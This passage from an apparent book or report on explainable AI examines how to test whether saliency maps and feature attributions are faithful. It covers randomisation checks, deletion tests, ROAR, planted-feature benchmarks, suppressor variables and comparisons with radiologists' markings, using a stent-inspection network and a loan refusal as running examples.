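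The demand for certainty is harder to defend. Suppose 95% of the applicants who satisfy an anchor's rule get the same decision. Under the theorem, the anchor is still uninformative for deep trees, because any particular group of applicants could all belong to the other 5%. Yet someone who used the rule to predict the decision for a random applicant it covers would be right 95% of the time. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a version based on high probability would be a useful extension.

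The counterfactual result also has a narrow scope. When the bank states that €2,000 more in savings would have led to approval, Alice learns the decision for that case but nothing about others, such as €2,500 more, or €2,000 more after she has changed jobs. The nearest counterfactual would be informative about other cases, since every closer input gets the same decision as Alice, but practical software searches for a close one without proving that it is the nearest.

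The definition also measures information rather than understanding. No explanation is informative to an engineer who knows every parameter of the network, because $\mathcal F$ already contains only one function. A heatmap can still save that engineer hours of work by suggesting where to look. Günther and colleagues accept such uses in debugging and exploration, where a wrong hint does little harm.

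### Certified stability

For high-stakes uses, the most constructive response is to supply the missing knowledge along with the explanation. A certified stability guarantee, for example, proves that an explanation or decision changes by no more than a stated amount anywhere in a stated region. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are informative if they are stable around the input, even when the model is complex elsewhere. Their explanation cards build on this idea.

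Suppose the bank reports that Alice's score falls by 4 points per €1,000 of extra savings, and proves that the rate stays between 3 and 5 points for the next €2,000. She then knows that saving €2,000 more will lower her score by 6 to 10 points if her other entries stay the same. A limit on the model's slope can also support a counterfactual. If the suggested change brings her score 10 points below the refusal threshold, and no change of €1,000 can move the score by more than 5 points, she can save up to €2,000 less than suggested and still not be refused.

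The difficulty of such a proof depends on the model. For a single decision tree, software can list every leaf that an applicant in the stated region could reach and check that they all give the same decision. A sufficient set of features is also a certificate, since fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Létoffé and colleagues report fast methods for finding such a set in several families of classifiers, but for others the problem is computationally hard. Testing 1,000 nearby inputs is easier, but it supports only a statistical claim because it can miss a narrow exception between them.

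To be informative, the certificate must also concern a quantity with a known link to the model's output. A stable gradient, for example, limits how the score can change. A proof that Grad-CAM's red region on the semiconductor wafers hardly moves would not establish such a limit.

For the stent network, the main obstacle may be that the certified region is too small. A guarantee might cover only changes in brightness too slight for a person to see, while the inspector wants to know what the network would output if the scratch were absent. Removing a scratch changes some pixels a great deal, so the retouched photograph could easily fall outside the region. The manufacturer would then have to run the network on that photograph to learn the output.

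## Tests run on the model itself

The stent manufacturer has no correct heatmaps to compare its own with, but it can run tests on the network. It can scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes, hide the highlighted pixels and see whether the score falls, or repeat the explanation and see whether the result stays the same. Such tests have shown that some popular methods produce maps that barely depend on the model. The tests are much less useful for showing that a map is faithful, and different tests often rank the same methods in different orders.

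### Replacing learned weights with random ones

A trained network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change if random numbers replace those weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised one block of layers after another, from the output back towards the pixels, and compared each new map with the original. After 17 blocks, the image classifier Inception v3 had lost everything it had learned.

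The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, because it multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backprop's. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model.

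A photographed bird remained recognisable in integrated gradients maps after many blocks of the network had been randomised, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the bird stays visible whatever the gradients are. An inspector who sees only absolute values could mistake a randomised network's map for a real explanation.

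Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM again produced different maps from those for networks trained on the true labels, while Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

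### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can fail this test because of the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a map may reasonably highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. They conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. Stent photographs are more like the digits than the paired images, because they all show one similar object.

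Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the usual similarity measure rewards noise. For two patches with the same average value, the measure reduces to

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of random noise have a covariance near zero, so a program that colours pixels at random gets almost the best possible result. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps explain why they do so well.

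Randomisation also changes the network less than one might expect, because many networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, so a method could improve its result on the randomisation test only by becoming less faithful.

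In a second test, the researchers replaced highly ranked regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the score. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

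Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two revisions. "Smooth" randomisation averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise of this kind seems to account for only a small part of the gap. The "efficient" version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's complexity,

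$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of their values. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, $q$ is 0.25. But a histogram ignores position. If randomisation only moved the red patch from the clamp to the strut, $q$ would be 0, the same as for a map that had not changed.

Reruns on newer networks have not settled the matter. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied the test to VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and to the vision transformer ViT-B/16. After full randomisation, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the pixels very differently than before, yet their maps kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 to the originals. Both methods colour whole segments, whose borders come from the photograph. A provider could report a pass or a failure depending on which measure it used.

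*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and both revisions to three convolutional networks, including the modern ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM scored zero or close to it throughout. Such scores would normally count as excellent on the original test, but the paper suggests the measurement may be flawed and describes these metrics as unsuited to Grad-CAM.

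Procedures also vary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen by chance, while *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of one type and treats the result only as a complementary check. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), how the random weights are drawn also matters.

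Some researchers still infer too much from a passed randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed greatly under randomisation and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but randomly coloured pixels would have changed just as much. Sarpong and Commey describe passing as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient, and the test can support no stronger claim. It is still worth running because it needs no new data or training and can rule out a method that ignores the network.

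### Hiding the highlighted pixels

Deletion tests compare a map with the model's behaviour more directly. In the version that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with RISE, software removes pixels in order, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and runs the network after each of $K$ steps. If $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after step $k$, the result is the average score

$$D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

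A low $D$ means the score fell early, as it should if the top pixels mattered. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a high average score is better.

This kind of test could catch the misleading heatmap from the stent factory, because hiding the area it marked red would barely lower the score. But as with occlusion, the result depends on what the software puts in the hidden area.

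*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such artificial images reduce a network's accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut the accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there. Much of the fall had come from testing the first network on a kind of image it had not been trained on, and a deletion test cannot separate that effect from the loss of important pixels.

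The choice of filling can also change which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from theory and examples that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to it. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) filled gaps with random numbers and found that SHAP's average insertion score was worse than a random ranking's. This could mean that SHAP chose the wrong features, or that the filled-in values produced inputs on which the classifiers' scores meant little.

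Some methods also have an advantage because they resemble the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a feature, should in theory set the upper limit on deletion and insertion when the test tracks changes in probability. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps directly for these scores, then sensibly evaluates them with two kinds of filling. But a provider that built its heatmap this way could not use a good deletion score as independent evidence, because the heatmap was optimised for that score.

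*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) tested saliency maps for networks that outline objects and found that insertion and deletion ranked the methods differently, with insertion tending to favour broader maps. It recommends against ranking methods by insertion alone.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues developed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with unnatural images. They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. Because the new networks were trained on altered images, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information. For each method, they removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks at each level. A manufacturer following the same plan would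 have to train 25 networks for each method it tested.

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random choice of pixels, on three datasets and at every level of removal, and no better than an edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants of it, which average the squared gradients or take the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, did far better than random choice. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

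However, ROAR measures a series of newly trained models instead of the one in use. Suppose the stent network relies on glare from the clamp and a faithful map highlights it. ROAR removes the glare from all photographs and trains new networks, which learn to use the scratches instead. Their accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad result. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR as an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset.

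An experiment that Hooker and colleagues offer in defence of ROAR shows the same difference. They made data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until they reached the informative four. They regard the first result as a mistake. But all 16 features contained a shared source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative ones to subtract it, so the original model did depend on features that a new model could do without. The test without retraining is therefore more relevant to a provider that has to explain the model it sells, although its altered inputs make the result less reliable.

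ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did slightly better than a more detailed method, but that the difference largely disappeared when the detailed maps were blurred. A likely reason is that a network can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in ROAR and in a related test, ROAD. That bias could favour maps that are too coarse to show a hairline scratch.

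### Repeating the explanation

Stability is easier to measure. For methods that use random samples, the bank can explain Alice's refusal 20 times with different seeds and count how often the same three reasons rank highest. It should not just fix the seed, because that would give her the same list every time even though a different seed might have produced a different one.

For changes to the input, two common measures look for the worst case among slightly altered inputs $x'$:

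$$\max_{x'}\lVert e(x')-e(x)\rVert\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert e(x')-e(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}.$$

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map $e$. The local Lipschitz estimate divides that change by the size of the change in the input. Other measures take the model's response into account. If a dimmer lamp lowers the stent's score from 0.93 to 0.60, the network has responded to the light, and a faithful map may have to change too. The manufacturer should therefore record the scores along with the maps, and treat a change in the map as a fault mainly when the score and the reasons for it should have stayed the same.

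A more controlled test changes the input and the model together so that their effects cancel. *Unifying VXAI* lists this as a shift-invariance test, in which the explanation should not change. For a model that outputs $2x$, multiplying the gradient by an input of 3 gives an attribution of 6. If 10 is added to every input and the model first subtracts 10, the output is still 6, but the same method gives $2\times13=26$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 also changes from 6 to 26, though it stays at 6 if the baseline moves to 10 along with the data. The test therefore exposes a dependence on the baseline that a small change to the input alone might not reveal.

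Stability rankings depend on the measure used. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 explanation methods on six stability measures. On images, integrated gradients came first on the two measures above but between 11th and 13th on the other four. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the least stable on five of the six measures but came fourth and fifth on the remaining one.

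A stable map can still be wrong, like the Grad-CAM blobs on the semiconductor wafers. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution* found that stability and faithfulness conflicted among the methods it compared. The method that did best on deletion was the least stable, and the most stable was a gradient method that did less well on deletion. A hybrid of the two fell in between. A provider that selected its method by stability alone would have chosen the gradient method without learning that another did better on deletion.

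### When explanation methods disagree

Instead of repeating one method, a bank might run several and trust the features they have in common. A simple measure of agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two lists have in common,

$$\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}.$$

SHAP might rank Alice's savings, current account and credit history highest, while LIME ranks her current account, savings and loan duration highest. The lists share two of three features, so their agreement is 67%. A stricter measure counts only shared features in the same position, which gives 0% here. Other measures require a shared feature to have the same sign in both lists, since a feature may raise her risk according to one method and lower it according to the other.

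Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Their paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), measures how often explanations conflict and reports how practitioners respond. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to an online study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. These percentages may not hold for the whole profession, but they suggest that a heatmap in a product could reflect a developer's habit.

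Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For the scratch of depth 2, the gradient was 0 and integrated gradients gave 1, and both were right because they measure different things. Methods that share a weakness can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree on them, which means the amount of disagreement can be adjusted in training. If such training makes the model simpler, the explanations may well improve, but the provider would have to show that separately. Otherwise, high agreement on a model trained to produce it is weak evidence that the explanations are correct.

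### When the tests disagree

The tests have a disagreement problem of their own. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* presents LATEC, a benchmark that combines its 17 methods with 20 metrics on images, 3D scans and point clouds, 7,560 combinations in all. The networks include transformers as well as convolutional networks. Some of the results for images are hard to reconcile:

| Explanation method | A good result, out of 17 | A bad result, out of 17 |
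|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3rd on region perturbation | 15th on deletion |
| LRP combined with attention | 1st on pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD | 17th on sufficiency |
| Integrated gradients | 5th on insertion | 14th on deletion |

All of these metrics are meant to measure faithfulness. Region perturbation and deletion even work in much the same way, by hiding highly ranked parts of the image and measuring how the score changes. If they could choose the test after seeing the results, a provider could present the attention method as the best available and a critic could present it as the worst.

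Klein and colleagues checked whether metrics for the same property agreed more closely than random rankings would. The metrics did so in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and two other methods, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion and three others. Metrics can also agree because they share a flaw. The three metrics for how simple a map is agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues doubt them because all three treat pixels as unrelated and so rate a compact Grad-CAM blob as more complicated than scattered dots.

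Klein and colleagues found that Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, did consistently well on faithfulness and stability, and they recommend it as a starting point. None of the 18 earlier comparisons they reviewed had included it. They also found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks of the same general type, except for Grad-CAM and LRP. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), however, found that most of its metrics ranked methods inconsistently from image to image, and that the degree of consistency differed between datasets. It advises running a pilot study with many metrics on a small number of the user's own images, then comparing a few promising methods in detail.

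*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes another response, Meta-Rank, which merges the rankings from many combinations of dataset, model and test. This reduces the influence of any one odd result and may help researchers who want a generally good method. But the stent manufacturer has one network and one kind of photograph, so a ranking merged across other networks is only a rough guide to its own.

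Part of the disagreement comes from choices hidden inside the metrics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each metric into three: which inputs to compare, how to assess the explanation on each comparison, and how to combine the assessments. One of its examples is infidelity, which treats an attribution $\phi$ as a prediction of how much the score will change and measures the average squared error,

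$$\mathbb E_{x'}\Big[\big(\phi\cdot(x-x')-(S(x)-S(x'))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first choice changes the result for the scratch of depth 2, whose score stays at 1 until the depth falls below 1. The score's gradient at that depth is 0, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes 0.5 to each unit of depth.

| Attribution per unit of depth | Squared error if the depth becomes 1.9 | Squared error if the scratch disappears |
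|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients: 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The gradient scores better when the changes are small, but integrated gradients scores better when the scratch is removed completely, even though the formula, model and scratch are the same. An inspector who wants to know whether the stent would have passed without the scratch needs the comparison with removal. The manufacturer could settle this kind of disagreement by deciding what the map is for and writing the comparison into the test plan before seeing any results.

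Other disagreements remain because nobody can check the metrics against correct explanations. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) give an example in which one faithfulness metric ranked the gradient first of three methods and another ranked it last. They argue that without correct explanations, researchers cannot establish whether a metric is valid, or measures what it should. Researchers can still study its reliability, which the team's software, MetaQuantus, tests by changing the image or the network. Minor changes that leave the predicted class the same should hardly affect the metric's result, while disruptive changes should affect it a lot.

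A metric that fails either check is a poor basis for an acceptance criterion, and a manufacturer can run both checks on its own network. Even a metric that passes both may consistently measure the wrong thing. A reliable ranking of methods also does not set a pass mark. Klein and colleagues state that their benchmark compares methods with one another and does not evaluate how faithful any single method is. Hooker and colleagues used random rankings and edge filters as controls, which at least provide a minimum that a heatmap should beat. The margin required above that minimum depends on how the inspector will use the heatmap.

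## Tests against a known answer and against expert markings

Researchers lack correct heatmaps to test against, but they can build a network for which they know most of what a heatmap should show. They plant a feature such as a watermark in the training images, make sure the network has to use it, and measure how much of each heatmap falls on it. Popular methods do poorly on such tests, especially when the tester doesn't know what to look for. In medicine, researchers more often compare heatmaps with radiologists' markings, but the result also depends on whether the model uses the same parts of the image as a radiologist would.

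### Planting a feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each one a new label at random. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of a region. A network that looks only at the birds will be right about half the time, so a network with an accuracy above 95% must be using the alteration. Without the random labels, a network could ignore the alteration and use the original content. For example, if a watermark were added to every photograph of a defective stent, the network could still use the scratches.

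The score is the share of the total attribution that falls in the region $F$ where the alteration can appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. A correct map should score close to 100%, while a map of random numbers scores about the share of the image that $F$ covers.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. On those 70, none of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) scored consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, so nearly a third fell on pixels that were of almost no use to the network.

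The maps were often better at showing a watermark's presence than its absence. A network can classify a photograph as negative because a corner has no watermark, and a correct map would then highlight the empty corner. In the stent factory, an explanation of why a part passed could mislead for the same reason. SHAP also found watermarks more easily when they were clearer, although a provider most needs help with the faint ones.

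The researchers ran a similar test on text. They randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The model reached 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, so someone reading the weights would hardly have noticed the articles.

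These tests depend on the assumption that the model uses the planted feature. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compares attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs for which the relative importance of features is supposed to be known. Zhou and colleagues object that a model trained on such images could use the background alone, even if the object in front also predicts the label. A map that ignored the object would then be correct but score badly. *AttributionLab* (2023) addresses this problem with a fully synthetic setting, in which researchers design both the network and the data. The paper acknowledges that such settings may look primitive compared with real ones.

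*FunnyBirds* (2023) is closer to ordinary photographs. It contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Researchers know exactly which pixels belong to each part, and they can remove a single part and measure the effect on the model's score. Because every species has all five parts, a bird without a beak cannot be mistaken for a valid example of another species.

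*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses one linear and three non-linear image tasks whose informative pixels are known by design. Popular explanation methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or an edge filter.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A manufacturer that suspects the network is relying on the clamp's glare can test this without a heatmap, by adding the glare to photographs of good stents and counting how many the network now rejects. A heatmap would be more valuable if it could reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations can do this.

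Researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they gave one class a shortcut: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as defective if more than 85% of these images moved to the shortcut's class, and compared defective networks with "normal" ones, for which the figure was below 10%.

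The table gives the results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays. The numbers measure structural similarity between two maps, where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
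| Normal network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective against normal network, image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging, because the maps mark the tag when the network relies on it. But the second row is not much lower, so the maps also tend to mark the tag when the network does not use it. An engineer who saw red on the tag could easily reject a sound network.

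The third row represents a tester who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without one. Guided Backprop's maps are nearly the same for both networks. The other methods' maps differ more, but the tester has no normal network to compare with, and two sound networks can differ just as much. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), two networks of the same design trained on the same chest X-rays produced SmoothGrad maps with a similarity of only 0.18 for one condition and 0.27 for another. All the methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

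*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Its method also compares explanations of defective networks with those of sound ones. Even if these explanations differ, a provider with only one network has to recognise the defect without a second set to compare.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants not warned about shortcuts, the defective classifier got a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The normal classifier got 4 either way. The maps may therefore have made people slightly more cautious, but only to the point of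 indecision.

A warning about possible shortcuts did not lower the SmoothGrad median. Only participants who used TCAV rejected the defective classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, so it can't find an unsuspected shortcut either.

### A useful feature that carries no information

Clark and colleagues count an attribution as a false positive if the pixel has no statistical relationship to the target, meaning the thing that the model predicts. But the best possible model may need such a pixel. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a minimal case in which feature 1 is a signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, and feature 2 is the disturbance alone:

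$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=s.$$

Suppose a scratch makes a strut one unit brighter, and the lamp above the production line is sometimes dim and sometimes bright. The network measures the brightness of the strut ($x_1$) and of the empty background ($x_2$). The four situations in the table are equally common.

| Stent and lamp | Strut | Background | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless, dim | 3 | 3 | 0 |
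| Flawless, bright | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Scratched, dim | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Scratched, bright | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The strut's brightness alone doesn't show whether a stent is scratched, because a brightness of 4 occurs with and without a scratch. The background alone doesn't help either, because it is equally bright for good and bad stents. Subtracting the background's brightness from the strut's removes the effect of the lamp and gives the right answer every time. A feature that improves predictions in this way without being predictive on its own is called a suppressor variable.

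For a scratched stent under the dim lamp, marginal SHAP compares each feature with its average, which is 4 for the strut and 3.5 for the background. The strut gets $4-4=0$ and the background gets $-(3-3.5)=0.5$, which is the whole difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.5. A heatmap of these values would be red on the empty background and blank on the scratch, although the network is perfect. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25.

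*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists many other methods that attribute importance to suppressors, including gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives many of these results mathematically. Several of the researchers, including Haufe, work at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute. They argue that nobody has defined what a correct explanation would be, because developers usually design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. With LIME, they say, the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance.

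### Is it an error to highlight a suppressor?

According to Haufe and colleagues, most people who use attributions assume what they call the statistical association property:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

that is, if feature $j$ gets a significant attribution $e_j$, it has a statistical relationship with the target $y$. An inspector who sees red on the background will probably infer that something there is related to defects, and may dismiss a sound network. A researcher looking for causes of a disease could waste time on a suppressor in the same way. By this standard, highlighting the background is an error.

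The opposing view is that an attribution should describe the model, and an engineer needs to know that the model subtracts the background. Turning up the lamp leaves the output unchanged because both features rise together, but a shiny cloth behind the stents would brighten only the background and make the network miss scratches. A map that left the background blank would hide this weakness.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. Changing the background alone would change the output, even though the background does not differ between good and defective stents. A provider therefore has to decide which kind of claim its heatmap is meant to support before it can test whether the heatmap is correct. For Alice's refusal, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment favours an explanation of the model. If the loan model used a suppressor, that explanation should include it. Changing the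 suppressor would be poor advice on how to become more creditworthy, though, because it would affect her score but not her ability to repay.

The distinction also matters for discrimination. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model may be exploiting a link between sex and the target, or using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another input. An attribution looks the same in both cases, so an auditor has to examine the data as well as the model.

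Deletion tests do not settle the question, because hiding the background makes the network less accurate, so the red background looks justified. Simple models are no safer, because a reader who can easily see the weight of −1 in $x_1-x_2$ but doesn't know about the lamp may still conclude that a bright background is a sign of a good stent. This is a real objection to the claim that interpretable models explain themselves, but it concerns what readers infer about the world from the weights, which still describe the calculation exactly.

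The Pattern method gives the second kind of answer by relating the model's output to each feature separately. In the stent table, the output has a covariance of 0.25 with the strut and 0 with the background, so the background gets no importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* extends the idea to non-linear models. The manufacturer would still need another method to find out about the shiny cloth.

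Haufe and colleagues propose reversing the usual order of development. Developers would first find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method to solve it, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They would improve qualities such as robustness only after these steps. This is demanding because some questions require knowledge of cause and effect that no dataset supplies. It is also unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

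### Radiologists' markings

Medical researchers can often compare heatmaps with images on which experts have outlined a disease. The best-known such comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Adriel Saporta and colleagues. Saporta's team tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and compared the results with expert judgement, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods consistently did worse than radiologists.

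*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used a radiologist benchmark for the same kind of X-ray. It counted a hit if the map's highest value fell inside the area experts had outlined. Arun and colleagues instead treated every pixel as a yes-or-no prediction and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This score is high if a map covers the diseased area without covering much else.

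| Images | Measure | Heatmaps | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 520 findings (Chapagai and colleagues) | Hit rate | Grad-CAM: 0.575 on a convolutional network, 0.381 on a vision transformer | Radiologists: 0.888 |
| Collapsed lung (Arun and colleagues) | Precision-recall area | Eight methods: 0.024 to 0.224 | Network trained to outline the disease: 0.404 |
| Pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) | Precision-recall area | Eight methods: 0.160 to 0.519 | Network trained to locate the disease: 0.596 |

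As a control, Arun and colleagues averaged all the expert markings in their training and validation data into a single map and used it for every patient, regardless of the X-ray. This map scored 0.142 for collapsed lungs and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, did significantly better on both tasks, but its maps changed too little when the researchers randomised the network. A stent manufacturer could use the same control, because a heatmap may score well just by highlighting the struts where most scratches occur.

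Results from other kinds of scan are no better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.41 on mammograms. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion and none pointed to its core.

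### Why a mismatch is hard to interpret

Comparing a saliency map with expert markings tests whether the map is plausible. It doesn't settle whether the map is faithful to the model, because a mismatch can come from an unfaithful map or from a model that relies on something the experts didn't mark. A match is just as ambiguous, as the misleading stent heatmap illustrates. The markings are evidence about faithfulness only if another test establishes what the model uses.

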